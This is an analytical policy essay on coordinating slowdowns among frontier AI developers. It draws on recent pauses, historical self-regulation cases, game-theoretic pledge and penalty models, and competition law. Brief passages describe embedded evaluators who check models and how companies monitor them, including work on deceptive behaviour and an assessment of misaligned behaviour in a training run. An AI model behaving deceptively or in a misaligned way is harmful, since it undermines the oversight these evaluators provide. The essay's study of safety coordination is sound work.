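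Nick Moës of The Future Society, an AI policy non-profit, warned that OpenAI risked being "replaced by Anthropic" if it kept slowing down while its rivals did not. eWeek's *OpenAI Slows AI Development After Hugging Face Breach* quotes him as saying that a pause therefore had to cover the whole industry. OpenAI's two-week halt, followed by a major release within weeks, was too short to test his prediction, but it shows that a leading company can stop briefly without losing its place.

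### Anthropic's delay

Anthropic also continued to show restraint after it dropped its promise to pause. *I take responsibility* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in October Amodei defended the company's record by pointing out that it had held back its Mythos model for four months and turned away companies controlled by China. On 30 November he announced that Anthropic had delayed its next model's pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data, by at least six weeks. The company wanted time to protect the model better from theft and to make it behave well more reliably.

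Amodei wrote that no security incident or credible suspicion of one had prompted the delay. If that is true, the delay is better evidence of voluntary restraint than OpenAI's pauses. Constantin (2026) reported in *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* that Anthropic was also moving more than 100 staff to safety work. As part of the same plan, it had stopped the general release of new advanced models until its safety and security measures caught up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*).

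As a trial, the company will also wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it for research on making future models more capable. Amodei wants the law to require every developer to wait 60 to 90 days. He would therefore accept a wait four to six times as long if his competitors had to accept it too, as one would expect from someone who believes he is in a prisoner's dilemma or a stag hunt.

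The AI Futures Project estimated how much time such measures would buy. Dewi Gould and J Bostock made similar calculations with the group's model in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (2026). (ASI stands for artificial superintelligence.)

| Measure | Estimated delay | Estimate by |
|---|---|---|
| Six-week delay in pretraining | 2 to 3 days until AI has dangerous capabilities | Lifland |
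| 14-day wait, kept up for every new model | About 2 weeks until AI research is fully automated, and 4 weeks until AI can do nearly all office work | Lifland |
| 14-day wait | 37 days until superintelligence | Gould and Bostock |
| 60-day wait | 126 days until superintelligence | Gould and Bostock |
| 60- to 90-day wait, from January 2027 | About 2 months until AI research is fully automated, and 3.5 to 5 months until AI can do nearly all office work | Lifland |

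The estimates in the table are medians or results from a single model of a very uncertain future, and Lifland thought 2 to 3 days was slightly too low. The delay in pretraining gains so little time because Anthropic's other research continues. The waiting period gains more because it applies to each new model, but researchers can meanwhile keep using the previous model, which is only slightly worse.

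Amodei, by contrast, called a six-week delay "very substantial", but he and Lifland were measuring different things. Customers may wait six weeks longer for Anthropic's next model, which could cost the company sales. But if its research falls only three days behind, it loses very little of its technical lead. In the earlier example, a limited pause that used up a month and a half of lead needed a 14 per cent chance that others would follow. If it used up only three days, about 1 per cent would be enough.

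In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, the mathematician Olle Häggström (2026) wrote that he thought the 14-day wait was far too short. Amodei's September essay had reminded him of a driver in thick fog near the Grand Canyon who slows from 90 kilometres an hour to 50 when he ought to stop. After reading Amodei's new essay, Häggström changed the driver's reduced speed from 50 to 85. He supposed that six more generations of Claude might follow once AI began to improve itself. Even if each wait delayed research by the full 14 days, the total delay would be only 12 weeks.

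Anthropic's shares jumped after the announcement, as Nolan (2026) noted in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*. Parekh (2026), in *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'*, cited a Reuters report that they rose about 8 per cent in early trading. Investors may have thought the delay would cost little or make an expensive accident less likely, or they may have been reacting to something else in the announcement. Whatever the reason, the rise is no evidence that financial markets punish a company for a delay of this size, at least when the company is already ahead.

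Some LessWrong readers suggested less flattering explanations for the pause in the comments on StanislavKrym (2026), *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*. One asked whether Anthropic had just finished pretraining one set of models and would have spent the next weeks refining them anyway. Another was suspicious because the pause would end at about the time a new Congress took office. A third replied that if the pause were a cover for racing ahead, an employee would probably expose it. Outsiders cannot rule out a normal gap between projects because training schedules are secret, but inspectors with access to the company's records could.

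No rival is known to have matched Anthropic's delay in model training. Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, published an essay the same day proposing shared safety standards and limits on how far AI should surpass human intelligence. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) reported no new pause by OpenAI alongside the essay, though the company had already delayed training in September.

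Another LessWrong commenter thought Anthropic could risk waiting because OpenAI had lost about as much time to its own safety problems that autumn and Chinese companies were falling further behind. That would fit a stag hunt better than a prisoner's dilemma, in which Anthropic would have used OpenAI's troubles to pull further ahead. But more than three months separated OpenAI's first pause from Anthropic's delay, and Amodei attributed the delay to his company's own higher standards, not to anything OpenAI had done.

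## Where other industries and sciences kept shared limits, and where they did not

AI companies' pledges are only a few years old, but other industries and sciences have tried to restrain themselves for decades. Their records show who gained by breaking a shared limit, whether others could detect it, what consequences the violator faced, and whether the limit held.

### The chemical industry's code without penalties

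In 1984 a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Accidents like this hurt the reputation of the whole chemical industry, because most Americans did not distinguish one company from another. Between 1980 and 1990 the share of the public with a favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30 to 14 per cent. In 1989 the industry's main American trade association created Responsible Care, a safety and environmental programme that all its members had to adopt.

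The programme listed more than 100 management practices but set no limits on pollution. Each company chose its own targets and graded its own progress once a year. One of the association's board members called its approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association could expel a company that persistently ignored the programme, but for at least the first decade it never did.

King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, checked whether members of Responsible Care, the chemical industry's self-regulation program, became cleaner faster than other chemical companies. They used government records of toxic emissions from 3,606 facilities between 1987 and 1996. About 1,500 companies owned these facilities, and between 130 and 160 of those companies were members. King and Lenox weighted emissions by toxicity, estimated how much a facility of a given size and type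 would normally emit each year, and measured how far each facility was above or below that estimate.

Companies that joined were dirtier than similar companies that did not, and they then improved more slowly. The second finding is less certain because it lost statistical significance when King and Lenox allowed for lasting differences between companies, though that test relied on the few that joined or left after 1990. Members may also have reported their emissions more fully at the start, which would have made them look worse than they were. King and Lenox were therefore cautious about concluding that the programme slowed its members' improvement, but they found no sign that it had helped. Emissions across the industry fell by nearly half over the decade. Non-members improved faster after 1990 than before, while members improved at about the same rate as before.

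Responsible Care offered companies a private benefit, a better reputation, for joining, whether or not they cut their pollution. That benefit was worth most to companies with something to hide. *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities* (Lenox, 2004) discusses both problems as adverse selection (the worst companies are the keenest to join) and moral hazard (members make less effort because outsiders cannot tell).

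The industry later changed the programme. In the Duke Chronicle's *fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002), an industry representative responded to the research by citing a new management system and a compulsory security programme that outsiders would verify. King later wrote in the Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?* that effective programmes rely on pressure from campaign groups or the threat of government regulation, and often use third parties to check compliance.

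### Nuclear plants that inspect one another

American nuclear companies built a stronger system after the accident at the Three Mile Island power plant in March 1979. Later that year they founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which sends teams that include staff from other companies to inspect each plant. INPO keeps its ratings from the public, but tells chief executives how their plants compare with other companies' plants. The ratings also affect what a company pays the industry's own insurer, so a careless operator pays more even if it never has an accident.

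Rees's *Hostages of Each Other* draws on more than a hundred interviews to describe how badly many plants were run before the accident and how much INPO changed them. The title refers to the risk that a disaster at one company's plant could turn the public against all of the companies. The chemical companies had faced a similar danger after Bhopal, but INPO could do much more about a member that ignored it.

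INPO's strongest threat was to involve the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the government agency that licenses the plants, which Rees called a "regulatory gorilla in the closet". According to King and Lenox, INPO twice showed the commission its assessment of a plant, and in one case the commission ordered a shutdown. Unlike the five developers in the earlier example, the nuclear companies could have a defector punished without giving up their own precautions.

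Not everyone saw the regulator as something to be feared. POGO's *Who the Hell is Regulating Who?* (1996), by a group that investigates the American government, accused the commission of favouring the industry and leaving some "high priority" safety issues open for nearly 20 years. It is also hard to tell how much of the improvement INPO caused, because every American nuclear operator joined, leaving no non-members for comparison, and the government tightened its own rules after the accident.

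Nuclear companies also had little to gain by defecting. Most sold electricity in their own territories at prices that regulators set, so a nuclear company that skimped on safety, unlike an AI company, could not use the savings to take a rival's customers.

### How trade rules changed the ozone game

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), once common in refrigerators, spray cans and foam, damage the ozone layer that protects people from ultraviolet light. A country that gave them up would bear the whole cost but share the benefit with the rest of the world. Under the Montreal Protocol of 1987, which every country eventually joined, governments agreed to phase them out.

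The Montreal Protocol's original trade rules, in UNEP's *Article 4*, required members to stop importing CFCs from non-members within a year of the treaty taking effect, and provided for a later ban on importing products that contained CFCs. A non-member could avoid the import bans by keeping to the treaty's limits and supplying data to prove it.

The economist Scott Barrett thinks these rules changed countries' incentives. The five-developer example can show how. Suppose the developers are countries, and each also earns 1 from every other country it trades with, but countries that keep the limit stop trading with those that break it.

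| Number of other countries keeping the limit | Payoff from keeping it | Payoff from breaking it |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1 | 4 |
| 1 | 2 | 5 |
| 2 | 5 | 6 |
| 3 | 8 | 7 |
| 4 | 11 | 8 |

Without the trade ban, a country always gained 1 by breaking the limit. The ban turns the game into a stag hunt, because a country now does better to keep the limit once three others are keeping it. The first few countries still have to be persuaded to join. A treaty can solve this by taking effect only when enough countries have signed (four in the example). The Montreal Protocol could take effect only once at least eleven countries, together accounting for two-thirds of the world's consumption, had joined.

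In a laboratory experiment, Barrett and Dannenberg (2019, *Coercive Trade Agreements for Supplying Global Public Goods*) let groups make trade depend on contributing to a common good. Groups tried this less often when a majority had to approve it than when a single player could impose it, but those that tried it were more likely to end up cooperating. Groups also earned more on average under majority approval. A few countries that impose penalties on everyone else may therefore do worse than a larger group that agrees on them in advance.

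The ozone treaty was attractive for two other reasons. Rich countries paid poorer ones for the cost of complying, and had contributed $2.27 billion by July 2007 (Barrett, 2008, *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement*). The companies that made CFCs were also the best placed to make the replacements. Some large American producers were already patenting new chemicals and saw the treaty as a way to sell them around the world (Rabe, 2026).

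Barrett says the trade threat was so effective that members never had to carry it out. But the treaty's problem may have been easier to solve than the table suggests. *On the preconditions for large-scale collective action* points out that the benefits of acting outweighed the costs for most countries, and that some influential ones had enough to gain to act even if no others did. Barrett also called the starting conditions "unusually favourable".

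Someone eventually broke the limits on CFCs. Countries had reported that they stopped producing CFC-11, a major CFC, by 2010. But by 2013 its concentration in the air was falling more slowly than it should have, and in 2018 scientists announced that somebody was probably still making it. They traced about half of the extra emissions to eastern China by following polluted air back to its source. NOAA's *Factsheet for two papers* (2021) reports that worldwide emissions rose from about 56,000 tonnes a year to 70,000, then fell to 52,000 in 2019 after governments responded.

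The scientists could catch the cheating because CFC-11 drifts around the world and they were measuring it at 13 remote sites, but gaps in the network kept them from finding where the rest came from. The network has since weakened, and the World Meteorological Organization has warned that the world is losing its ability to track the ozone layer's recovery, according to Arete News' *Ozone recovery advances as the global monitoring network shrinks* (2026). The ozone layer itself is doing better, and the 2025 Antarctic ozone hole was one of the least severe in over two decades (WMO, 2026). However, factories still use some ozone-destroying chemicals as raw materials. Down To Earth's *Repair delayed* (2026) cites new research suggesting that leaks of these chemicals, along with space debris, could delay full recovery by up to a decade.

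### The pause in genetic research

In July 1974 the biochemist Paul Berg and ten colleagues published a letter asking scientists everywhere to put off certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which is made by combining genetic material from different organisms. They worried that bacteria carrying new genes for toxins, drug resistance or cancer might escape from a laboratory. The signatories included Stanley Cohen and Herbert Boyer, who had helped invent the technique and stood to gain as much as anyone from using it.

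No breach of the moratorium is known. It lasted about seven months, until some 140 people, most of them scientists, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California in February 1975. They agreed that most of the work could resume under precautions that matched its risk, including weakened bacteria that could not survive outside a laboratory, but that the most dangerous experiments should still wait. In 1976 the National Institutes of Health, the main American funder of medical research, turned these ideas into rules for the scientists it funded.

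A scientist who broke the moratorium could win a race to a discovery only by publishing the result, which would reveal the breach. The scientist then risked losing the respect of colleagues and, once the funder's rules were in force, research grants. Scientists also lost little by waiting, because the pause was short and everyone expected it to end.

The temptation grew when money became involved. In 1977 scientists in San Francisco who were racing to copy the gene for insulin used a piece of bacterial DNA that the National Institutes of Health had not yet approved. They destroyed the results and repeated the work with approved material, but the public learned of the breach only months later. The following year a Harvard team took its attempt to make human insulin to a high-security laboratory in England to satisfy the rules. Genentech, a company that Boyer had co-founded, avoided the strictest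 precautions by building the gene chemically, and succeeded first. (The Harvard experiment failed because of contamination, so the rules were not the only reason it lost.)

AI developers can repeat only part of this. Releasing a model makes it public, much as publishing does for a scientific result, so a limit on release is fairly easy to check. But a company can profit from training a model secretly and using it internally, whereas a biologist in 1974 gained little from a discovery nobody knew about.

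### Companies that make DNA to order

Biologists can now order custom DNA from companies, some of which check that the buyer is legitimate and that the order is not for something dangerous, such as part of a deadly virus. Checking costs money and can delay an order, so a supplier that skips it can be cheaper and faster, while the harm from a misused order could fall on anyone. The careful companies are in much the same position as the hockey players, and many of them want a rule requiring checks. *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Hopkins, 2026) lists industry support as one reason that compulsory screening has gained political momentum in the United States.

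On 5 November 2026 the American government issued its first binding policy on synthetic DNA. 王 (2026) reports in *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* that scientists with federal funding will have to buy synthetic DNA, and the benchtop machines that make it, from approved suppliers that verify customers and screen orders. The requirements will take effect in stages over 340 days, ending in about October 2027.

The policy reaches suppliers through their customers. Suppose a supplier makes a profit of 20 per cent on its sales before the cost of screening, which is 2 per cent of its revenue. If federally funded scientists account for a tenth of its sales, losing them would cost it as much as screening. If they account for more, screening is more profitable, whatever other suppliers do.

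Suppliers with few federally funded customers have much less reason to change. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* argues that Congress should extend the rules to all buyers, and says the legislation has already been drafted. The United Kingdom, the European Union and New Zealand are working on measures of their own. Hopkins thinks foreign suppliers may also adopt screening to keep access to American buyers, which would spread the practice without a treaty.

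Not all bioscience suppliers screen their orders and customers yet. *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (Monrad, Janika and Tessa, 2026) sets a goal for more than 80 per cent of suppliers to screen both by 2030. It also aims to keep criminals from finding out which suppliers are lax. This secrecy makes it harder for careful companies to identify a defector, unless they rely on an inspector who can keep secrets. AI companies face the same difficulty with their defences against theft.

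### What carries over to AI

| Case | Who gained by defecting | Could others see it? | Cost to a defector | Did the limit hold? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Responsible Care | Members that saved money on pollution control | Emissions were public, but hard to compare | Almost none in the first decade | Members improved no faster than non-members |
| INPO | Operators that saved on safety, though they won few customers | Yes, through inspections | Higher insurance costs, embarrassment, possible shutdown | Largely, according to Rees |
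| Montreal Protocol | Countries and factories that kept using cheap CFCs | Yes, but it took years | Lost trade and payments | Yes, with a serious breach after 2010 |
| Recombinant DNA | Scientists racing to a discovery | Usually, on publication | Lost reputation, later lost grants | Yes, for about seven months; later rules had breaches |
| Gene synthesis | Suppliers that saved time and money | Only partly | Federally funded customers, as the new policy takes effect | Too early to tell |

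The limits that held best penalized defection, gave others a way to discover it, and let people carry on with most of what they wanted to do. Households still had refrigerators, biologists could still work with bacteria, and nuclear companies still sold electricity.

Some conditions in AI favor shared limits. Only a handful of companies are at the frontier, compared with about 1,500 in the chemical study, so each can watch the others more closely and would bear more of the damage from an accident that discredited the industry. Nash found that trade associations adopt environmental codes in industries the public considers dangerous or untrustworthy, and AI companies increasingly have that reputation.

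The greatest difference between these cases and superintelligence is how much can be gained by breaking a shared limit. Some governments and companies expect superintelligence to give them lasting power over rivals, which no one expected from selling CFCs or skipping a safety check at a power station. The ozone treaty's penalties worked on countries that had fairly little to gain from cheating. A lost customer or a higher insurance bill would hardly deter those who expect lasting power.

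Cheating may also be harder to detect in AI. A training run leaves nothing in the air for a distant instrument to measure, though it needs a lot of electricity and many chips. The ozone scientists publicly announced the cheating about five years after the first signs of it. If AI developers decided every six months whether to keep a restriction, a five-year delay would last ten rounds. In the earlier repeated game, that is long enough to tempt the impatient developer to cheat, but not the patient one.

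No safer product can yet replace a more capable AI model in the way that new chemicals replaced CFCs. Customers can keep using existing models during a delay, but this does not satisfy a company that wants to build the next one. A company that invented a much safer way to train powerful models might provide such a replacement. Like the chemical producers with their patents, it would profit from a rule that made everyone adopt its method. The ozone treaty benefited from the same motive, though critics would call such a rule regulatory capture, and they might be right.

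### Why famous successes can mislead

Asilomar and the Montreal Protocol are well known largely because they worked, so people who want an agreement on AI often mention them. Suppose 100 groups try to set a shared limit and 20 succeed. If historians write about 15 of the successes and 8 of the failures, a reader will think that shared limits work about 65 per cent of the time, when the true figure is 20 per cent.

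Efforts to slow climate change have often failed. According to Barrett, a 1988 conference in Toronto called for a 20 per cent cut in the world's carbon dioxide emissions by 2005, but by 2004 emissions had risen by 32 per cent. Austria, Denmark, Italy and Luxembourg each promised to meet the target alone, and none did. In 1992 the European Community offered to adopt a carbon tax if other rich countries did the same. They refused, and it dropped the tax. The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 set binding limits for some countries, but its penalty for missing them was a larger cut in the next period, which a country could escape by negotiating an easier target.

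Biology had a much worse failure at about the time of Asilomar. The 1972 treaty banning biological weapons had no system of inspections, and the Soviet Union signed it and then secretly built the largest biological weapons programme in history. Scientists who knew only about the public moratorium on recombinant DNA would have greatly overestimated their field's restraint.

Responsible Care is the most discouraging of the five cases, and the only one in which a large group of similar companies stayed outside. This let King and Lenox estimate what might have happened without the programme. The same comparison isn't possible for INPO or the Montreal Protocol because everyone joined, so some of the improvements credited to them may have happened anyway.

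## Agreements among developers: conditional pledges, outside inspection and competition law

AI developers could make pledges that take effect only once enough of them have joined, a condition the ozone treaty set for countries. They could also inspect one another's work, as American nuclear companies do with their plants, and promise to share the gains from AI so that losing the race would matter less. None of this requires waiting for a law. Each measure changes the incentives in a different way, but competition law makes some of them risky to use.

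### Pledges that wait for enough signatures

Suppose five developers can each sign a pledge to test every model before release. The pledge takes effect only if at least four sign. In the prisoner's dilemma, the payoffs are the same as in the earlier example. In the stag hunt, a company that skips its tests loses 2 once at least three rivals are testing, because its accidents then stand out and drive customers away.

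| Number of other developers testing | Payoff from testing | Payoff from skipping, prisoner's dilemma | Payoff from skipping, stag hunt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| 3 | 5 | 6 | 4 |
| 4 | 7 | 8 | 6 |

The pledge does not change the payoffs in the table, but it protects signatories from the −1 in the top row, which a company gets if it tests alone. A company that signs first does not have to start testing until three others have promised to do the same.

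In the stag hunt, a conditional pledge is enough to get every developer to test. Without one, a developer should test only if it thinks each rival is at least 61 per cent likely to test, because testing is the better choice only when at least three of the four rivals also test. With a pledge, it can sign first and see who else signs. Once four have signed, each gets 5 by testing and 4 by cheating. The fifth developer then joins because it gets 7 by joining and 6 by staying out. Nobody needs to check on the others, since a developer that cheats does worse even if it isn't caught.

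In the prisoner's dilemma, signing is just as safe, but each signatory gains by breaking the pledge. With four signatories, each gets 5 by testing and 6 by secretly skipping its tests. As before, the fifth company prefers to stay out. Raising the threshold to five would give it a reason to sign, because without it the pledge would not take effect and it would get 0. But any company that did not believe in the danger could then block the pledge, and signatories could still cheat secretly.

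Companies can see clearly how many developers have signed a pledge, which partly addresses Geoffrey Irving's worry that companies will not act on ambiguous signs of what their rivals are doing. It can still be unclear whether the signatories are keeping their word.

### Penalties for breaking a promise

A penalty of just over 1 would stop the secret cheating in the example. *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) adds penalties like this to the earlier model of a race between safe and unsafe teams. Before the race, two teams can pledge to work safely, and the pledge binds them only if both accept it. If one cheats, the other team or an outside institution can slow the cheater down. A team that refuses the pledge faces no penalty.

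Some teams in the model refuse to make agreements but work safely anyway, some refuse and work unsafely, and some agree and then cheat. The rest keep their agreements but work unsafely against a team that refuses to make one. Some of these teams also punish cheats.

This last habit can remove the gain from refusing an agreement. In the earlier example, an unsafe team worked 1.5 times as fast and the prize was worth 100 per round. Two teams that keep an agreement get 50 each. If either refuses, both work unsafely, and each gets 75(1 − p) on average, where p is the chance of a setback. An unsafe team therefore gains nothing by refusing when p is above 33 per cent, which is also when safety becomes better for both. Without agreements, safe development spread only when p was above 78 per cent. If nobody cheated and making agreements did not reduce payoffs, the dilemma zone would disappear.

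Whether cheats survive depends on how much speed honest teams lose by punishing them. In one set of simulations, an honest team slows itself by 0.3 to slow a cheat by 1. Its speed falls from 1 to 0.7 while the cheat's falls from 1.5 to 0.5, so the honest team finishes first. In another set, punishing a cheat slows the honest team by 1 as well, which would bring it to a standstill, and some cheats survive.

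Han and colleagues preferred voluntary agreements to punishing every unsafe team, because such punishment discouraged speed even when risk was low and all the teams gained from moving fast. Like their earlier work, their analysis leaves out harm to the public, which a team that refuses to sign can cause without penalty.

The model also assumes that teams can see cheating and slow down any team that cheats. AI companies have no obvious way to slow a rival's research, but if a rival broke the agreement, they could stop sharing safety methods with it or publicise the breach so that it lost customers and recruits. The paper suggests using a cheat's public reputation against it.

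### Inspectors inside the companies

No penalty works until someone discovers the breach, and in the repeated game, quick detection could make up for impatience. Inspectors can help even if they often miss things. Suppose that they have the same chance, q, of catching a cheat in every round, and that cooperation ends for good once they do. If mutual defection pays 0, restraint is at least as good as cheating when

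q ≥ (T − R)(1 − δ) / (δR).

With five developers, T is 8 and R is 7, so the impatient developer (δ = 0.5) needs to face only a 14 per cent chance of exposure in each round, and less than 2 per cent is enough for the patient one (δ = 0.9). With ten developers, T is 9, and the impatient developer needs to face a 29 per cent chance.

Amodei proposed in September 2026 that every frontier company admit embedded evaluators. They would check that the company was following its safety practices and keeping its commitments, report incidents, and examine how it trained its models as well as the finished products. ABC News reported that the evaluators would have offices, access badges and company laptops. They would have no legal powers, unlike the bank supervisors Amodei cited as a precedent.

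The argument for having outside evaluators work inside a company is that they have often tested a model only in its final form, shortly before release. Apollo Research, a group that studies deceptive behaviour in AI, points out in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that such tests could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. A model can do damage while only the company's staff are using it. The danger also depends on how well the company monitors its models, which a test of the model alone does not show.

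Anthropic was the first to act on the proposal. On 15 October 2026 it announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that a team from METR had begun to receive employee-like access and would publish its risk assessments. Anthropic was also working with SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture, and had begun talks with others, including Hugging Face. It wrote that evaluators should not own shares in the company they assess, which partly addresses Dave Karpf's fear of another Arthur Andersen.

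Six METR employees can use Anthropic's internal tools almost as freely as its own risk team can, and the company cannot veto the publication of their analysis, according to 春夏冬's *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (2026). However, EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reported that Anthropic can require them to remove some sensitive findings.

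OpenAI signed narrower agreements with four organisations on 16 November. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, was glad that OpenAI had chosen credible partners without being forced to, but thought the terms fell short of Sam Altman's September promise to match Anthropic. Apollo Research will have six people at OpenAI for four months and publish two reports. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but cannot ask for a removal merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently, though it may report that OpenAI refused to confirm something.

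METR's first assessment at OpenAI covers misaligned behaviour in the company's largest reinforcement learning run so far. The assessment could reveal a great deal about that run, but it would be a poor way to check a pause, because a company could stop one run and start another. To verify a limit on speed, inspectors would need to know about all of a company's large training runs. No such limit exists yet, and the evaluators are mainly looking for dangerous behaviour in the models.

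Other companies have promised less. *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that the signatories of the White House accord of September 2026 agreed to work with "independent auditors", who would assess whether AI systems worked as their designers intended. The accord gave no dates. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) reports that in early December the six signatories (SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic) agreed to hire an external auditor by the end of the year. They also promised minimum internal standards for their safety controls by 31 January 2027. The promises remain voluntary, and the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

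Hiring an auditor does not by itself make cheating less profitable. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that the evaluations may achieve little if the evaluators lack access or resources, or if their findings barely affect the company's decisions. For inspections to support a shared restriction, rivals must also learn of a breach soon enough to respond, so METR's right to publish is as important as its access.

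### Sharing the prize

Developers could also make winning alone less attractive or losing less painful. In 2018, OpenAI promised to stop competing with a safety-conscious project and start assisting it. This promise, known as the Assist Clause, would remove a close rival from the race. In the model where the smallest lead decides the winner, the leader's safety level is its lead over the nearest rival divided by enmity. If enmity is 0.5 and the leader is 0.05 ahead of the second team and 0.4 ahead of the third, its safety level is 0.1 and the chance of disaster is 90 per cent. If the second team helps the leader instead of competing, the nearest rival is 0.4 behind, so the leader can raise its safety level to 0.8 and the chance of disaster falls to 20 per cent.

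The clause in OpenAI's charter that promises help to a rival project is too vague for anyone to rely on. It would typically apply when the rival had "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years". Felstead (2026), in *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations*, notes that the charter does not define a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" or explain how to measure whether one is close to success. OpenAI would be judging a competitor and could always decide that it was not careful enough. The rival might also reject the help, since accepting it could mean revealing its methods.

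The Windfall Clause, which Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues proposed in 2020, would reduce what a company gains from winning. The company would promise to give away a large part of its profits if AI made it extraordinarily rich. In the earlier example with a 5 per cent risk of catastrophe, a lone builder gained 10 from winning and lost an average of 5 from the danger, so building alone was worth 5. A promise to give away 60 per cent of the prize would cut the gain to 4 and the value of building alone to −1, which would turn the prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt.

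This works only if the company wants the money for itself. A promise to donate profits does little to restrain someone who is racing for power or fame, or who would have given the money away anyway. It also does little for the losing companies, because the money goes to society instead of them. By the time the payment is due, the winner may be rich enough to fight any attempt to collect it, and Han and colleagues note that the clause would need substantial legal machinery. But signing costs a company nothing unless it makes an enormous profit, so companies should be more willing to sign.

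### When cooperation is illegal

Competition law can penalise companies for cooperating even when the public would benefit. In the stag hunt version of the five-company pledge, the last company gains only 1 by joining, so it would stay out if it judged that the legal risk of signing outweighed that gain.

Section 1 of America's Sherman Act prohibits agreements "in restraint of trade". Courts treat the most blatant kinds, such as price fixing, as illegal whatever their purpose. They judge most others under the "rule of reason", weighing the benefits to competition against the harm. Felstead argues that a coordinated pause could be among the most useful safety measures, but that a court could easily see it as a restriction on output, one of the classic offences. OpenAI could probably decide alone to stop competing without breaking the law. But it could hardly assist a rival without the rival's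 consent, so carrying out the Assist Clause might count as an illegal agreement.

A sincere concern for safety may not be a defence under competition law. In 1978 the US Supreme Court ruled against the National Society of Professional Engineers, which had forbidden its members to compete on price and argued that cheap engineering would endanger the public. One competition expert in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) thought this ruling arguably prevents courts from weighing a safety benefit against a loss of competition.

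European law raises similar problems. In *AI & Antitrust*, Hua and Belfield (2021) examined fourteen kinds of cooperation, including the Assist Clause and the Windfall Clause, under Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union. Article 101 bans agreements that restrict competition but exempts some whose benefits make up for the harm. It can apply to any foreign company with customers in the EU. Fines can reach 10 per cent of worldwide turnover, and private claims can cost even more. Hua and Belfield concluded that several forms of cooperation could break the law, but that companies could avoid serious problems by designing them carefully.

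Companies face less risk under competition law when they cooperate without limiting what they sell. They can develop common tests, report accidents to one another, share safety methods and write open technical standards. OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models in 2025, though only models they had already released. Felstead suggests that fear of regulators may have kept them from sharing unreleased ones. A common testing standard is easier to defend legally than an agreed limit on the pace of development, but it does less to slow a race.

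In 2023, Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett proposed a scheme that combines conditional pledges with outside inspection. A developer whose model failed a test for dangerous abilities would pause the related work and notify its rivals, which would pause similar work until adequate precautions were in place. They considered versions that relied on public pressure, an agreement among developers, a shared auditor or a legal requirement, and they recognised that competition law could be an obstacle. The versions based on an agreement face the greatest legal risk, while a legal requirement to pause would remove the need for companies to agree.

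The National Cooperative Research and Production Act already protects some joint work. Courts judge qualifying research ventures by the rule of reason, and companies that register them can limit their liability to actual damages instead of triple damages. But the act excludes agreements that restrict output. Felstead proposed amending it to allow temporary limits tied to a specific danger, such as a newly discovered ability. A 2015 law exempts companies from antitrust law when they share information about cyberattacks, and he thought Congress could extend the idea to other risks from AI.

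In 2026, AI companies made a much broader request when they approached Congress and regulators about an antitrust exemption for a coordinated slowdown, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. By calling the bid "moat-digging", the administration repeated the objection that a slowdown would protect the leading companies like a cartel. Federal Trade Commission chair Andrew Ferguson questioned whether companies that wanted both safety rules and an exemption were sincere, according to Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*. Outside the government, Hanley and Rao (2026) called the request "a ruse" in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*.

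Senators had more modest plans. *AI Safety Regulation Pushed by OpenAI and Anthropic* (Mills, 2026) reported that a bill introduced in July by Jim Banks and Adam Schiff would give an antitrust exemption to AI companies that share information about threats. *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026) reported that senators had at one stage secured a narrow exemption in the annual defence bill. Such an exemption would help companies warn one another about dangerous behaviour in their models but would not let them agree to slow down.

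Most of the experts the U.S. Chamber of Commerce consulted opposed a special exemption but welcomed guidance. One pointed to a long history of industries using safety as a pretext for standards that harmed competition. Several recommended business review letters, in which the Justice Department tells companies how it views a specific plan before they carry it out. The department and the Federal Trade Commission withdrew their general guidelines on cooperation between competitors in December 2024. Ferguson dissented from the withdrawal, so he might be open to writing new ones. Evan Miller, a competition lawyer, also thought companies had more room to cooperate than one might assume from the argument over an exemption (Miller, in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*).

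In a favourable letter, the Justice Department would tell companies what it intended to do, but customers could still sue without the government's permission, as four subscribers did when they accused AI companies of coordinating a slowdown in September. A developer that pauses alone, as Irving proposed, avoids most of this risk because it has made no agreement, but it also has no promise that its rivals will pause.

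## Rules from governments and agreements between states

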